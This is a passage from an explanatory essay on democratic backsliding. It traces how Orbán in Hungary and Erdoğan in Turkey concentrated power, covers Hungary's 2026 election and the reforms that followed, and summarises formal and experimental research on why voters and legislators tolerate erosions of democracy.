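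Some of these appointees could have brought down a new government. The Fundamental Law requires a three-member Fiscal Council to consent to any budget, and the president can dissolve parliament if it hasn't passed one by 31 March. After an election defeat, two Fidesz appointees on the council could block the budget, and a president chosen by Fidesz could then call a new election.

### Ordinary rules in an unusual combination

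Established democracies have many of these rules. Britain elects its parliament in constituencies with a single round of voting. Politicians draw the electoral map in many American states. German legislators elect constitutional judges to 12-year terms by a two-thirds majority. Scheppele's 2013 essay *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* argues that checking a country's laws one by one therefore misses the problem. Like Frankenstein's monster, the system is made of normal parts, and the danger comes from how they work together.

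Hungary's constituencies could give one party two thirds of the seats, and its rules required two thirds to change that party's decisions. Fidesz could therefore choose the judges alone with 45% of the vote, while a successor with 51% might be unable to replace them. In Britain, a party can also win a large majority of seats with a minority of the vote, but the next government can repeal its laws with a majority of one. Germany requires two thirds to amend its constitution, but seats roughly follow votes, so the main parties have to agree.

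Scheppele argues against judging a legal system by a checklist, but she doesn't give a precise test for which combinations of rules are dangerous. A practical approach is to ask how much a party with 45% of the vote can change, and how many votes its opponents would need to reverse those changes.

### "The voters approved it"

Orbán's government replied that it had acted lawfully and that voters had repeatedly endorsed its programme. Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, the last time with 54% of the list vote and a 20-point lead. The old constitution formally dated from 1949 and described itself as temporary, and the electoral system had favoured the largest party since 1990. The government also changed some laws after European courts ruled against them.

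Much of this is true. Scheppele acknowledges that Orbán's handling of the war in Ukraine would have made him hard to beat in 2022 even in a fair election. But Fidesz hadn't campaigned in 2010 on replacing the constitution, and it never held a referendum on the new one. After that, voters heard mostly the government's side.

Fidesz also never won close to two thirds of the vote. If seats had matched votes, it would probably have governed after most of these elections, although it would have needed a partner in 2014. It could not have rewritten the constitution alone after any of them. Winning elections gave Fidesz a good claim to govern, but a much weaker claim to bind later parliaments.

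### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a lawyer who had been a Fidesz member for about 20 years, broke with the party in 2024 after the president pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. He took over a little-known party called Tisza, which won the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 with a record turnout of almost 80%. The final vote and seat totals below come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) and XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026).

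| 2026 election | List votes | Constituencies | List seats | Total seats | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 | 106 |
| Fidesz | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 | 77 |
| Our Homeland (far right) | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Fidesz had tilted the rules further before the vote. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), by the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports "no level playing field". The authorities had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 without an independent body, and parliament had removed the limits on campaign spending. Public broadcasters favoured the government, which used state resources to campaign. The observers still assessed voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and nearly all the counts.

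The rules gave a large bonus to whichever party won most constituencies and a smaller one to Fidesz. Fidesz received both in earlier elections. In 2026 the large bonus went to Tisza, which won 96 constituencies, the same number Fidesz had won in 2014. Fidesz kept only the smaller bonus of around ten seats, which can decide a close election but not one lost by almost 15 points.

Tisza came first in those constituencies partly because most other opposition parties withdrew, leaving it little competition for opposition votes. Only five parties registered national lists. Tisza is also conservative, so voters could reject Orbán without helping the left, which many had refused to do in 2022. Magyar spent most of two years campaigning in the countryside, sometimes in six or eight villages a day, according to *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026). Earlier opposition leaders had rarely campaigned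 outside the big cities, although Orbán's majorities depended on rural seats.

Magyar reached voters without the traditional media, more than 80% of which supported the government. Tisza's candidates posted on social media half as often as Fidesz politicians but reached two to three times as many people, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint project of several Hungarian civil society groups. The report attributes the government's collapse mainly to economic crises that reduced its support until it could no longer hide its unpopularity.

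On the podcast Democracy in Question?, the political scientist Zsolt Enyedi also cites economic stagnation, along with scandals, fatigue with the government and a united opposition. He adds that European Union membership made it harder for Orbán to turn to open repression. A Hungarian prosecutor tried to charge Magyar over a minor incident in a nightclub, but the European Parliament, of which Magyar was a member, refused to lift his immunity.

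Orbán controlled the electoral rules until the end and still lost, although Scheppele wrote in 2022 that he could stay in power "indefinitely" as long as he controlled them. She was right that the rules could turn a minority of votes into two thirds of the seats, but not for a party well behind a single popular rival. Orbán had relied on winning real votes in an unfair contest, and he conceded on election night. Venezuela's Maduro also lost the vote in 2024, by a far larger margin, but his electoral council declared him the winner.

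The same rules then helped Tisza. If seats had matched votes, it would have had a small majority of about 106, and Fidesz and its appointees could have blocked any change to the constitution. It won 35 more seats than that, which put it eight above the two-thirds threshold. Political Capital calculates that this time the winner would have reached two thirds even without winner compensation. As in 2014, the extra seats came from the constituencies, and Tisza's share of the list seats (48%) was lower than its share of the vote.

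### Undoing the system

Magyar became prime minister in May and called on Polt, President Tamás Sulyok and other Fidesz appointees to resign. They refused at first, but Magyar had the votes to override them. The Polish government elected in 2023 had made only modest progress against a hostile president and constitutional court because it lacked such a majority.

On 13 July parliament passed the 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law in a 139–6 vote that Fidesz boycotted. The amendment ended Sulyok's term, set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges and let the court elect its own president, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. It also widened the court's power to review budget and tax laws, abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority.

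Scheppele had expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to stall the most important reforms, but Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. Večernji list's *Mađarski predsjednik potpisao zakon koji završava njegov mandat* reports that he said he had no choice because it complied with the law, but warned that it set a harmful precedent. In 2013, Fidesz itself had stopped the court from reviewing the content of such amendments, so the judges had little scope to help him.

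| Post | Fidesz-era holder | Term was due to end | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Tamás Sulyok | 2029 | Parliament removed him and elected András Baka in August |
| President of the Constitutional Court | Péter Polt | 2037 | Left under the age limit; the judges elected Pál Sonnevend in November |
| Prosecutor general | Gábor Bálint Nagy | 2034 | Resigned in the summer; parliament elected Péter Fejes in November |
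| President of the Supreme Court | András Zsolt Varga | 2030 | Judges gained the power to start his removal |
| Fiscal Council | Three members | 2029, 2031 and 2034 | Lost its veto over the budget |

The Constitutional Court has changed only in part. Parliament elected Sonnevend as a judge in July and five more judges in September, according to Portfolio's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026). If the other seats were full, judges from the Fidesz years still held nine of the 15 seats in early November and eight after the deputy president's term ended later that month. The term of András Koltay, the head of the media regulator, runs until 2030.

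Magyar's first bill phased out the state of emergency under which Orbán had ruled by decree. Magyar's government also proposed returning 21 universities from private foundations to public ownership and closing the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated Orbán's critics. In May the EU agreed to release €16.4 billion it had withheld from Hungary if the government carries out reforms to fight corruption and strengthen judicial independence. The Fundamental Law remains in force until Hungary adopts a new constitution, which the government has promised to write after a public consultation.

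Tisza is removing officials with some of the methods Fidesz used. Fidesz ended Baka's term early by changing the constitution, and Tisza ended Sulyok's the same way, after which Baka replaced him. Both parties removed judges by changing an age limit. Orbán called the July amendment an act of tyranny, and Human Rights Watch said it recalled the Fidesz era. Baka supported removing Sulyok. He argued that Orbán had designed the system to survive an election defeat, according to Libertatea's *Președintele Ungariei și-a semnat propria „demisie” prin modificarea Constituției* (2026).

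Much of the amendment is an improvement because it makes the government easier to check and replace. A later majority will need two thirds for fewer laws, and the Constitutional Court has more power over the government's budgets. The age limit of 70 restores a rule that Fidesz had dropped. HírTV's *Kétszer elutasították az államfő jelöltjét, most megválasztották az új legfőbb ügyészt* (2026) reports that parliament twice rejected Baka's first nominee for prosecutor general before electing Fejes, which is some sign of independence among the new officials.

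Other changes are more worrying. The amendment bars anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years, or won a seat in three elections, from standing again. This excludes Orbán and many senior Fidesz politicians but hardly anyone in Tisza, which had no seats before 2026. Fejes's nine-year term will outlast the next two elections, as the terms of Fidesz's appointees would have.

The electoral system is a harder test because Tisza now benefits from it. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele names replacing it as one of three immediate priorities, along with reforming the Constitutional Court and restoring judicial checks. A proportional system would make it very unlikely that any party, including Tisza, could again rewrite the constitution alone.

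## How did Erdoğan concentrate power in Turkey?

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won Turkey's November 2002 election with 34% of the vote. Only one other party passed the 10% threshold for entering parliament, so the AKP received almost two thirds of the seats. Erdoğan had a disciplined majority, as Orbán did, but unlike Orbán he faced an army that had forced out governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997.

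### Bringing the army under civilian control

The generals had long influenced policy through the National Security Council, where they gave ministers advice that was risky to ignore. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, which expected civilians to control the armed forces. In 2003 parliament removed the executive powers of the council's secretariat and allowed civilians to lead it, a job that generals had always held. The EU began membership talks in 2005.

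Many Turkish liberals and European officials saw these reforms as democratizing, with good reason. Voters can't hold a government to account if officers can dismiss it, and the military was still a threat. In April 2007 the general staff posted a warning on its website against the AKP's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül. The government called an early election, won 47% of the vote and made Gül president anyway. The following year the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party.

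Prosecutors then targeted the army directly. In two sets of trials known as Ergenekon and Sledgehammer, they accused hundreds of officers, journalists and academics of plotting coups. A court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers in the Sledgehammer case in 2012, although defence experts had shown that documents supposedly written in 2003 used fonts first released in 2007. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that the trial had violated the officers' rights, and a court acquitted them at a retrial, but by then other people had taken their jobs.

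Many of the police, prosecutors and judges behind these trials followed Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States whose movement ran a large network of schools. The AKP had few sympathisers in the judiciary when it came to power, and Gülen's movement could supply educated ones.

In September 2010, 58% of voters approved a package of constitutional amendments that enlarged both the Constitutional Court and the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines judges. Judges and prosecutors would now elect most of the council's members. Some liberals campaigned for the package with the slogan "not enough, but yes". The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also thought the new council largely met European standards, according to its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017). But that October, candidates favoured by the justice ministry,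 several of them close to Gülen, won the seats elected by lower-court judges and prosecutors. The reform ended an older secularist elite's control of the courts and gave an organised rival group the chance to replace it.

In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force left their posts in protest at the trials. Twenty years earlier this might have brought down a government, but Erdoğan appointed successors. The army had been an undemocratic check on elected leaders, but also the strongest one, and neither parliament nor the courts had become more independent as it weakened.

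### Erdoğan loses allies and a majority

At the end of May 2013, police violently cleared a small protest against the redevelopment of Gezi Park in Istanbul. Demonstrations spread to nearly every province, and the interior ministry estimated that about 2.5 million people took part. Erdoğan called the protesters looters and refused to make major concessions. The protests had no single leader or party that could turn them into votes, and the AKP won the local elections the following March.

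Gülen's followers were more dangerous opponents because they worked inside the state. In December 2013 police arrested the sons of three ministers in a corruption investigation. Erdoğan called the investigation a "judicial coup". He transferred thousands of police officers and passed a law that gave the justice minister more power over the judges' council. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law, but the minister had already replaced many of the council's staff.

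Erdoğan became Turkey's first directly elected president in August 2014. The constitution still gave the president limited powers and required him to be neutral, so Erdoğan wanted to change it. The AKP made an executive presidency central to its campaign for the June 2015 election but won only 41% of the vote and 258 of the 550 seats, 18 short of a majority. A pro-Kurdish party, the HDP, passed the 10% threshold for the first time and took 80 seats.

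Coalition talks failed, and Erdoğan called another election without giving the second-largest party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), a chance to form a government. The constitution allowed this. Between the two votes, the ceasefire with Kurdish militants collapsed and an Islamic State bombing killed about 100 people at a peace rally in Ankara. The AKP campaigned on stability and won 317 seats in November. Voters may well have preferred a strong government at a frightening time, but Erdoğan had also been able to hold a new election within five months of a result he didn't like.

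### Emergency rule after the failed coup

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army blocked the Bosphorus bridges, bombed parliament and reportedly tried to kill Erdoğan. He appeared on television by video call and urged people to go into the streets. Civilians and police resisted, most of the army stayed out, and the coup had failed by morning. The International Commission of Jurists' *Justice Suspended* (2018) cites an official count of 246 dead. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement until his death in 2024. There is substantial evidence that officers who followed him took part, but less agreement on whether he gave the orders.

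Erdoğan used the failed coup attempt to remove far more people than could have joined it, as Chávez had done after the coup of 2002. The government declared a state of emergency within a week and ruled under it for two years. Its emergency decrees became law immediately, and the Constitutional Court decided it had no power to review them. Officials could dismiss people by putting their names on a list attached to a decree. Amnesty International's *No end in sight* reports that those dismissed received no individual reasons and had no effective way to challenge the decision.

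The UN human rights office counts at least 152,000 civil servants dismissed by the end of 2017, including 107,944 on the decree lists (OHCHR, *Report on the impact of the state of emergency on human rights*, 2018). The International Commission of Jurists counts 112,679 people dismissed for life by March 2018, plus 18,632 in a last decree that July. Its lower figure probably leaves out many people whose own institutions dismissed them.

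More than 4,200 judges and prosecutors, over a quarter of the total, lost their jobs after the July 2016 coup attempt. The judges' council suspended 2,745 judges the day after the attempt, so officials must have prepared lists in advance. In late July a decree discharged 149 generals and admirals, about four in ten. According to OHCHR, the government also closed 166 media outlets by decree, and about 300 journalists were arrested. In 2018 a businessman friendly to Erdoğan bought the country's largest remaining independent media group.

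*UN calls for Turkey to end state of emergency, curb violations* reports that Turkey's government rejected the UN's criticism as "biased" and "unacceptable". The government had a reasonable case for removing some officers quickly, since military aircraft had just bombed parliament, but a much weaker case for dismissing 5,705 academics or using emergency decrees to close medical centres.

### Finding loyal replacements

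Only about 4% of Turkey's roughly 3.5 million public employees lost their jobs, so most offices kept working. Shortages arose in jobs that took years to learn. The air force lost so many pilots that the government threatened to revoke the civilian licences of former military pilots working for airlines unless they returned.

The government took years to refill the courts. It relaxed the entry requirements for judges and shortened their training. The opposition said that most of the 900 judges appointed in April 2017 had links to the AKP. Reuters calculated from justice ministry data that in 2020 at least 45% of the country's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. That is more than 9,000 people, over twice as many as the purge had removed, because the government was also expanding the judiciary.

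Officials' loyalty was harder to test than their skill. Erdoğan had appointed Gülen's followers throughout the state, and they were well qualified but turned against him. Afterwards he relied more on nationalists, and the army promoted some of the officers whom the Sledgehammer court had imprisoned. The government also added oral interviews for new teachers, which critics said allowed officials to screen out opponents.

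The purge relied on crude signs of disloyalty, such as an account at a bank linked to Gülen or the use of an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that other software had connected nearly 11,500 phone users to ByLock without their knowledge. The government had reinstated more than 35,000 public employees by mid-2017. A commission then took until 2023 to rule on roughly 127,000 further appeals and accepted around 18,000.

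Erdoğan could therefore dismiss officials much faster than he could replace them. AI systems able to do skilled official work might weaken that limit. The purge still helped him despite the delay, because an inexperienced judge who owes the job to the government, and has just seen thousands of colleagues lose theirs, is unlikely to rule against it.

### The 2017 referendum

Erdoğan could now try again for an executive presidency. The AKP's 317 seats were 13 short of the three-fifths majority it needed to put constitutional amendments to a referendum, so it relied on the nationalist MHP. In January 2017 parliament approved the amendments with 339 votes. The ballot was meant to be secret, but several deputies showed their votes to others before casting them. More than ten HDP deputies were in jail at the time.

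The referendum on 16 April took place under emergency rule. "Yes" won with 51.4% of the vote, a margin of about 1.38 million votes, on a turnout of 85%. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Constitutional Referendum 16 April 2017* (2017) found that the vote was generally well administered but "took place on an unlevel playing field". The "yes" campaign received 76% of the campaign coverage that observers monitored on five television channels, and 92% on the main state channel. Senior officials compared "no" supporters to terrorist sympathisers, and police broke up some of their events. Three members of the national election board and 221 chairs of lower boards had also lost their seats because the purge removed them as judges.

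On the day of the vote, after counting had begun in some places, the election board decided to accept ballots without an official stamp, although they were invalid by law. The board's head, Sadi Güven, said that the ballots weren't fake and that the decision kept voters from losing their vote through no fault of their own (IBTimes UK, *OSCE observers say Turkey referendum was plagued by inequality and biased media*, 2017).

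The board couldn't say how many unstamped ballots there were. The CHP thought there might be more than a million, and a dissenting board member mentioned a public belief that there could be 2.5 million. Even at the higher figure, excluding them would have reversed the result only if more than about 78% were yes votes. The ballots therefore don't show that the opposition won, but the board removed a safeguard against fraud and left no way to check whether this changed the result. The contest was close, and the unequal campaign probably affected it more than the unstamped ballots did.

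### Which powers moved to the president?

| Power | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Running the government | A prime minister and cabinet, whom parliament could dismiss | The president, whom parliament can remove only by impeachment |
| Choosing ministers | The cabinet needed parliament's confidence | The president appoints and dismisses them alone |
| Issuing decrees | The cabinet needed a law from parliament allowing it to | The president needs no such law on executive matters |
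| Declaring an emergency | The cabinet, chaired by the president | The president |
| Setting the budget | Parliament could refuse to fund the government | If parliament passes no budget, an adjusted version of last year's applies |
| Calling early elections | The president could do so only if parliament couldn't sustain a government | The president can do so at any time, but must also stand down or face the voters |
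| Choosing the judges' council | Judges and prosecutors elected most of its 22 members | The president appoints six of its 13 members, including the justice minister, and parliament elects seven |

The president could now also lead a political party, and Erdoğan rejoined the AKP within weeks. Most of the other changes took effect after the June 2018 elections, which he won with 53% of the vote. Parliament kept some powers. Its laws override the president's ordinary decrees, and emergency decrees lapse if it doesn't approve them within three months. But to impeach him, it needs three fifths of its members to open an investigation and two thirds to send him to trial.

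Electing the president and parliament on the same day makes it likely that one party will control both, and a president who leads that party can influence who sits in parliament. The government argued that same-day elections would prevent deadlock, and that American and French presidents also belong to parties. The Venice Commission pointed out that the US Senate must approve a president's cabinet and judges, and that presidential systems separate the two branches so that they can disagree. It called the amendments a "dangerous step backwards". In its *Press release of the Ministry of Justice on the Venice Commission's report*, the Turkish Ministry of Justice rejected the commission's assessment as "deceptive and exaggerated".

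The president and his allies in parliament could choose every member of the new judges' council. The AKP and MHP held more than three fifths of the seats in parliament, enough to choose the seven members parliament elected, and the president appointed the other six. Judges could no longer elect any of the people who decided their careers, a right voters had approved less than seven years earlier.

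### Elections the opposition could still win

In March 2019 the CHP's Ekrem İmamoğlu was elected mayor of Istanbul by about 13,000 votes, after Erdoğan's party and its predecessor had governed the city for 25 years. The election board annulled the result because some polling officials weren't civil servants, although the law required them to be. It let the votes for district mayors and councils stand, even though those ballots had been in the same envelopes and handled by the same officials. İmamoğlu won the repeat election in June by about 800,000 votes, and Erdoğan accepted the result.

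From 2016, the interior ministry reduced voters' say in mostly Kurdish towns by removing dozens of HDP mayors over alleged terrorist links and appointing trustees to run their municipalities.

The opposition had its best chance at the presidency in May 2023, after inflation had reached 85% and earthquakes had killed more than 50,000 people. Six parties backed the CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Erdoğan received 49.5% in the first round and won the run-off 52% to 48%. He had raised wages and pensions before the vote and dominated television coverage, but the opposition had also spent months arguing over its candidate. İmamoğlu was more popular than Kılıçdaroğlu in many polls, but a court had convicted him of insulting election officials five months before the election, which made him a risky choice.

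In the local elections of March 2024, the CHP won 38% of the vote nationwide and the AKP 35%, the first time Erdoğan's party had come second in a national vote. İmamoğlu won re-election as mayor of Istanbul by more than 11 points. Turkish elections were still competitive enough for the government to lose cities, and the result made İmamoğlu the obvious opposition candidate for president.

### The case against İmamoğlu

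On 18 March 2025, Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree, which he needs to run for president. Police detained him the next morning, and on 23 March a court ordered him held on corruption charges. The CHP held its primary that same day, with İmamoğlu as the only candidate. The party opened the vote to everyone and said about 15 million people took part. Large protests followed, but he has been in prison ever since.

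His corruption trial began in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a criminal organisation that took bribes and rigged tenders, and are seeking a sentence of 828 to 2,352 years. He denies the charges. The court has adjourned until 4 January so that prosecutors can prepare their closing arguments, according to *Former Istanbul mayor's trial adjourned amid 8 releases* in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah.

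On 18 November 2026 another court sentenced İmamoğlu to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics over alleged vote-buying at the CHP's 2023 congress, which chose Özgür Özel as leader. The ban will take effect only if higher courts uphold it, as is true of his 2022 and 2025 bans. The next day Turkey's highest administrative court upheld the annulment of his degree. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* reports that this ends the administrative case, so he could be ineligible for the presidency even if he won every criminal appeal.

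The congress case has also split the CHP. Earlier in 2026 a court put Kılıçdaroğlu back in charge of the party, and Özel left with 90 other members of parliament to found the New Party, now the largest opposition group. If İmamoğlu's ban becomes final, Istanbul's city council could choose a new mayor, and a divided opposition might lose the post to Erdoğan's coalition, according to The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026).

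The government maintains that the courts act independently. LB.ua's *Суд у Туреччині заборонив головному опоненту Ердогана займатися політикою* (2026) reports that Turkey's judiciary also rejects claims of political pressure. Some evidence supports them. Most of the 436 defendants in the corruption trial are free while it continues, and courts have acquitted İmamoğlu of some charges. Some of the allegations could also be true, since a city of more than 15 million people awards many contracts.

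The evidence of political influence is stronger. İmamoğlu was convicted in 2025 of insulting and threatening Akın Gürlek, then Istanbul's chief prosecutor. Gürlek is now justice minister, according to *Jailed İstanbul mayor İmamoğlu sentenced to 2 years in insult case* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government. As minister, he presides over the council that promotes, transfers and disciplines judges. In the congress case, the court acquitted the mayor of İzmir, who had joined Erdoğan's party in October. His change of party doesn't prove that the verdict was political, but it does little to reassure opposition mayors, dozens of whom face charges.

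Erdoğan himself may also be unable to run again. His current term ends in 2028, and the constitution allows him another only if parliament calls an early election. That requires the votes of 360 of its 600 members, and his alliance won 323 seats in 2023. He therefore needs defectors, opposition votes or a new constitution.

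## Why do voters and legislators let it happen?

Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan all won elections after they began removing checks on their power, in countries where most people said they valued democracy. According to Svolik, between 70% and 90% of Venezuelans agreed throughout the 2000s that democracy was the best system of government despite its problems. Voters could have removed these leaders, and legislators could have refused to pass their laws.

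### Policy against fair elections

The answer that Svolik gives in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* is that voters care about both policy and fair elections, and that a leader can force them to choose. His model places policies on a line from left to right. Voter *i* prefers policy *x_i*, the incumbent offers *x_A*, and the challenger offers *x_B*, further to the left. The incumbent can also manipulate the election by an amount µ, which is the lead in vote share that he gains unfairly. All voters dislike manipulation equally, and γ, which Svolik calls civic virtue, measures how much. A voter's payoff is:

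- −(*x_i* − *x_A*)² − γµ² if the incumbent wins
- −(*x_i* − *x_B*)² if the challenger wins

A voter therefore sticks with a manipulating incumbent when

(*x_i* − *x_B*)² − (*x_i* − *x_A*)² > γµ²

Voters support the incumbent if they gain more in policy from the incumbent's victory than they lose from an unfair election. Voters near the midpoint between the two platforms gain little in policy from either candidate, so they abandon the incumbent first, while voters far to the right stay.

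Svolik measures the polarization of the electorate by π, the share of voters who sit in two equal groups at the ends of the line. The rest are spread evenly between them. The incumbent weighs the votes he gains by manipulation against the supporters he drives away, and his best choice, up to a limit of ½, is

µ* = (*x_A* − *x_B*) / [2γ(1 − π)]

The incumbent manipulates more when the platforms are further apart or more voters are at the extremes, and less when voters care more about fairness.

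In an illustrative example, 2,000 voters are placed on a line from −½ to ½, the platforms are at ¼ and −¼, and γ is 2.5. A fair election would end in a tie. There are two versions of the electorate, the first with voters spread evenly along the line and the second with half of them at the extremes.

| Electorate | Unfair lead (µ) | Votes shifted unfairly | Supporters lost | Result for the incumbent |
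|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread (π = 0) | 10 points | 100 | 50 | Wins 1,050–950 |
| Evenly spread (π = 0) | 20 points | 200 | 200 | Ties 1,000–1,000 |
| Polarized (π = ½) | 10 points | 100 | 25 | Wins 1,075–925 |
| Polarized (π = ½) | 20 points | 200 | 100 | Wins 1,100–900 |

In the evenly spread electorate, the incumbent does best with a lead of 10 points, because a lead of 20 would lose him as many votes as it gained. In the polarized electorate, he does best with a lead of 20. He would also do best with 20 in the evenly spread electorate if the platforms were twice as far apart.

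The incumbent cheats even when π is zero because an evenly spread electorate has few voters exactly in the middle. Svolik shows that a large enough group of these voters would stop him. With the numbers above, he would do best to run a fair election if just over 5% of voters had no preference between the platforms, since all of them would vote against him as soon as he cheated.

These equations come from a draft of the paper. In the version published in 2020, according to *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), some voters are uninformed and the incumbent can sway them by manipulation, but polarization still helps him.

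### Experiments in Venezuela and the United States

In late 2016 Svolik tested the model in a nationally representative survey of Venezuelans, who chose between two imaginary presidential candidates. He described each candidate's age, children, favourite sport, economic policy and plans for the electoral system. The personal details gave respondents other plausible reasons for a choice they might not want to explain. In the comparisons he analysed, the left-wing candidate would expand Chávez's social programmes and the right-wing candidate would close them.

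When both candidates promised to appoint impartial members to the Supreme Court and the electoral commission, the right-wing candidate received about 42% of the vote. That share rose by 17 points when only the left-wing candidate would leave the two bodies as they were, and fell by 13 points when only the right-wing candidate would do so. An undemocratic left-wing candidate would therefore have needed to gain about nine points from biased institutions to win. Svolik estimates that 29% of respondents were far enough to the left to stay with such a candidate, while 3% were far enough to the right to stay with an undemocratic right-wing candidate.

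Chávez's allies had controlled both bodies for more than a decade by then, so the experiment measured how willing Venezuelans were to leave captured institutions alone. They might have reacted differently to a first attempt to capture them. The main estimates also rest on only 459 observations.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, ran a larger experiment in August and September 2018. A representative sample of 1,691 Americans made 21,604 choices between candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates, chosen at random, took an undemocratic position, for example that a governor from their own party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

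In a survey experiment, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3% on average, a loss of 11.7 points. But the experiment assigned party and policies at random, which produced many unlikely candidates. The loss was only 3.5 points in match-ups between candidates with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see. Respondents' support for their own party's candidate fell from 63.1% to 54.8% when that candidate was undemocratic, so about one supporter in eight left. Respondents were especially lenient towards executive aggrandizement and restrictions on assembly. They punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democracy.

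Losing 3.5 points would defeat a candidate who would otherwise win 53% of the vote, but not one who would otherwise win 55%. Voters may therefore be a useful check in close contests but almost no check in safe seats.

Graham and Svolik also studied Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. The day before the election, Greg Gianforte, one of the two main candidates, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so they could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won. The pattern matches their experiment, although assaulting a reporter isn't the same as weakening a court.

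Voters in Istanbul did punish a power grab in 2019, when İmamoğlu won the repeat election by a far larger margin than he had won the annulled one. A study by Svolik, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, found that changes in turnout contributed more to this result than vote switching. Some government supporters seem to have stayed at home, and more opposition supporters voted. Svolik's model omits abstention, although it is probably the easiest protest for a voter who detests the other party.

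### Why early steps are hard to judge

Respondents in these experiments read one undemocratic proposal, stated plainly and without a defence. Outside the experiments, voters are more likely to see a complicated court reform that its supporters say will make judges more accountable.

In a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, which Grillo and colleagues review, voters dislike autocrats but can't tell whether their leader is one. Some leaders are "closet autocrats" who want power for its own sake, and others are ideologues who want only to change policy. Both may ask for the same reform, because the ideologue also needs more authority to carry out an ambitious programme. Voters accept reforms up to a certain size. Both kinds of leader can propose exactly that much, in which case voters learn nothing from the proposal about which kind they have.

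Even when a leader's actions help voters tell an aspiring autocrat from a reformer, voters can be slow to learn which they have. Suppose that one new leader in ten is an aspiring autocrat, the rest are reformers, and an autocrat is twice as likely as a reformer to take each of a series of steps. The chance that the leader is an autocrat is 18% after one step, 31% after two, 47% after three and 64% after four. A voter who waits until autocracy is the likelier explanation will act only after the fourth step, by which time the leader may control the judges and broadcasters.

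Courts face a similar problem because they usually review one law at a time, while Hungary's new rules were dangerous mainly in combination. The Turkish liberals who supported the 2010 judicial reform also had reasonable arguments at the time.

The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) that gradualism is itself a cause of backsliding, because small abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Politicians who disagree about whether democracy is in danger will also disagree about whether to boycott an election, join forces or carry on as usual.

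Grillo and colleagues conclude from the closet-autocrat model that established democracies are more vulnerable, all else equal, because people there think aspiring autocrats are rare and so tolerate larger reforms. This could help explain why Svolik found no clear fall in the risk of incumbent takeover as democracies age.

But Svolik doubts that uncertainty can explain why voters keep re-electing such leaders. Opposition politicians and journalists criticised Orbán and Erdoğan for years before Freedom House downgraded their countries. Uncertainty explains a leader's first term well but the fourth poorly, unless supporters have reason to disbelieve the critics.

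### When do checks deter a leader?

Supporters often have reason to doubt the opposition's warnings, because an opposition party gains if voters turn against the government and so may raise false alarms. In a model by Miller, also covered in Grillo and colleagues' review, power grabs are least likely when both sides have a good chance of winning ordinary elections. An incumbent who is almost certain to lose has little to fear from trying to hold on illegally. If the incumbent is almost certain to win, the opposition raises false alarms so often that he might as well attempt a power grab. In this model, a public that is more willing to protest can even make matters worse, because it gives the opposition more reason to raise false alarms.

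In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy can erode in two ways. Voters keep a popular leader who weakens democracy because they expect any replacement to be worse, or an unpopular leader manipulates elections because he can't win them otherwise. Venezuela followed the first path under Chávez and the second under Maduro.

Parties can also deter each other from tilting the rules in their own favor. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine model two parties that alternate in power. Each holds back as long as the other does, because once one tilts the rules, both will do so from then on. This works only if neither party can gain much by tilting the rules and both can tilt them to a similar degree.

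Deterrence failed, at least at first, in the recent fight over American electoral maps. After Republicans in Texas redrew districts in their own favour, voters in California approved a map that favoured Democrats. In *Milan Svolik Asks*, a March 2026 Democracy Paradox podcast interview, Svolik said that such retaliation might persuade parties not to start another round. Hungary's opposition couldn't retaliate in this way after 2010 because it held less than a third of parliament and controlled no comparable institution.

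The models differ on whether polarization helps a leader who undermines democracy. In Svolik's model, it encourages the leader to manipulate elections. In Grillo and Prato's, the leader takes alarming new powers but then uses them mildly, and moderate voters who had feared worse reward him out of relief. This works less well in a polarized electorate, where more people have already made up their minds. Such models can show that an argument is consistent, but not how common each situation is.

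### Why legislators go along

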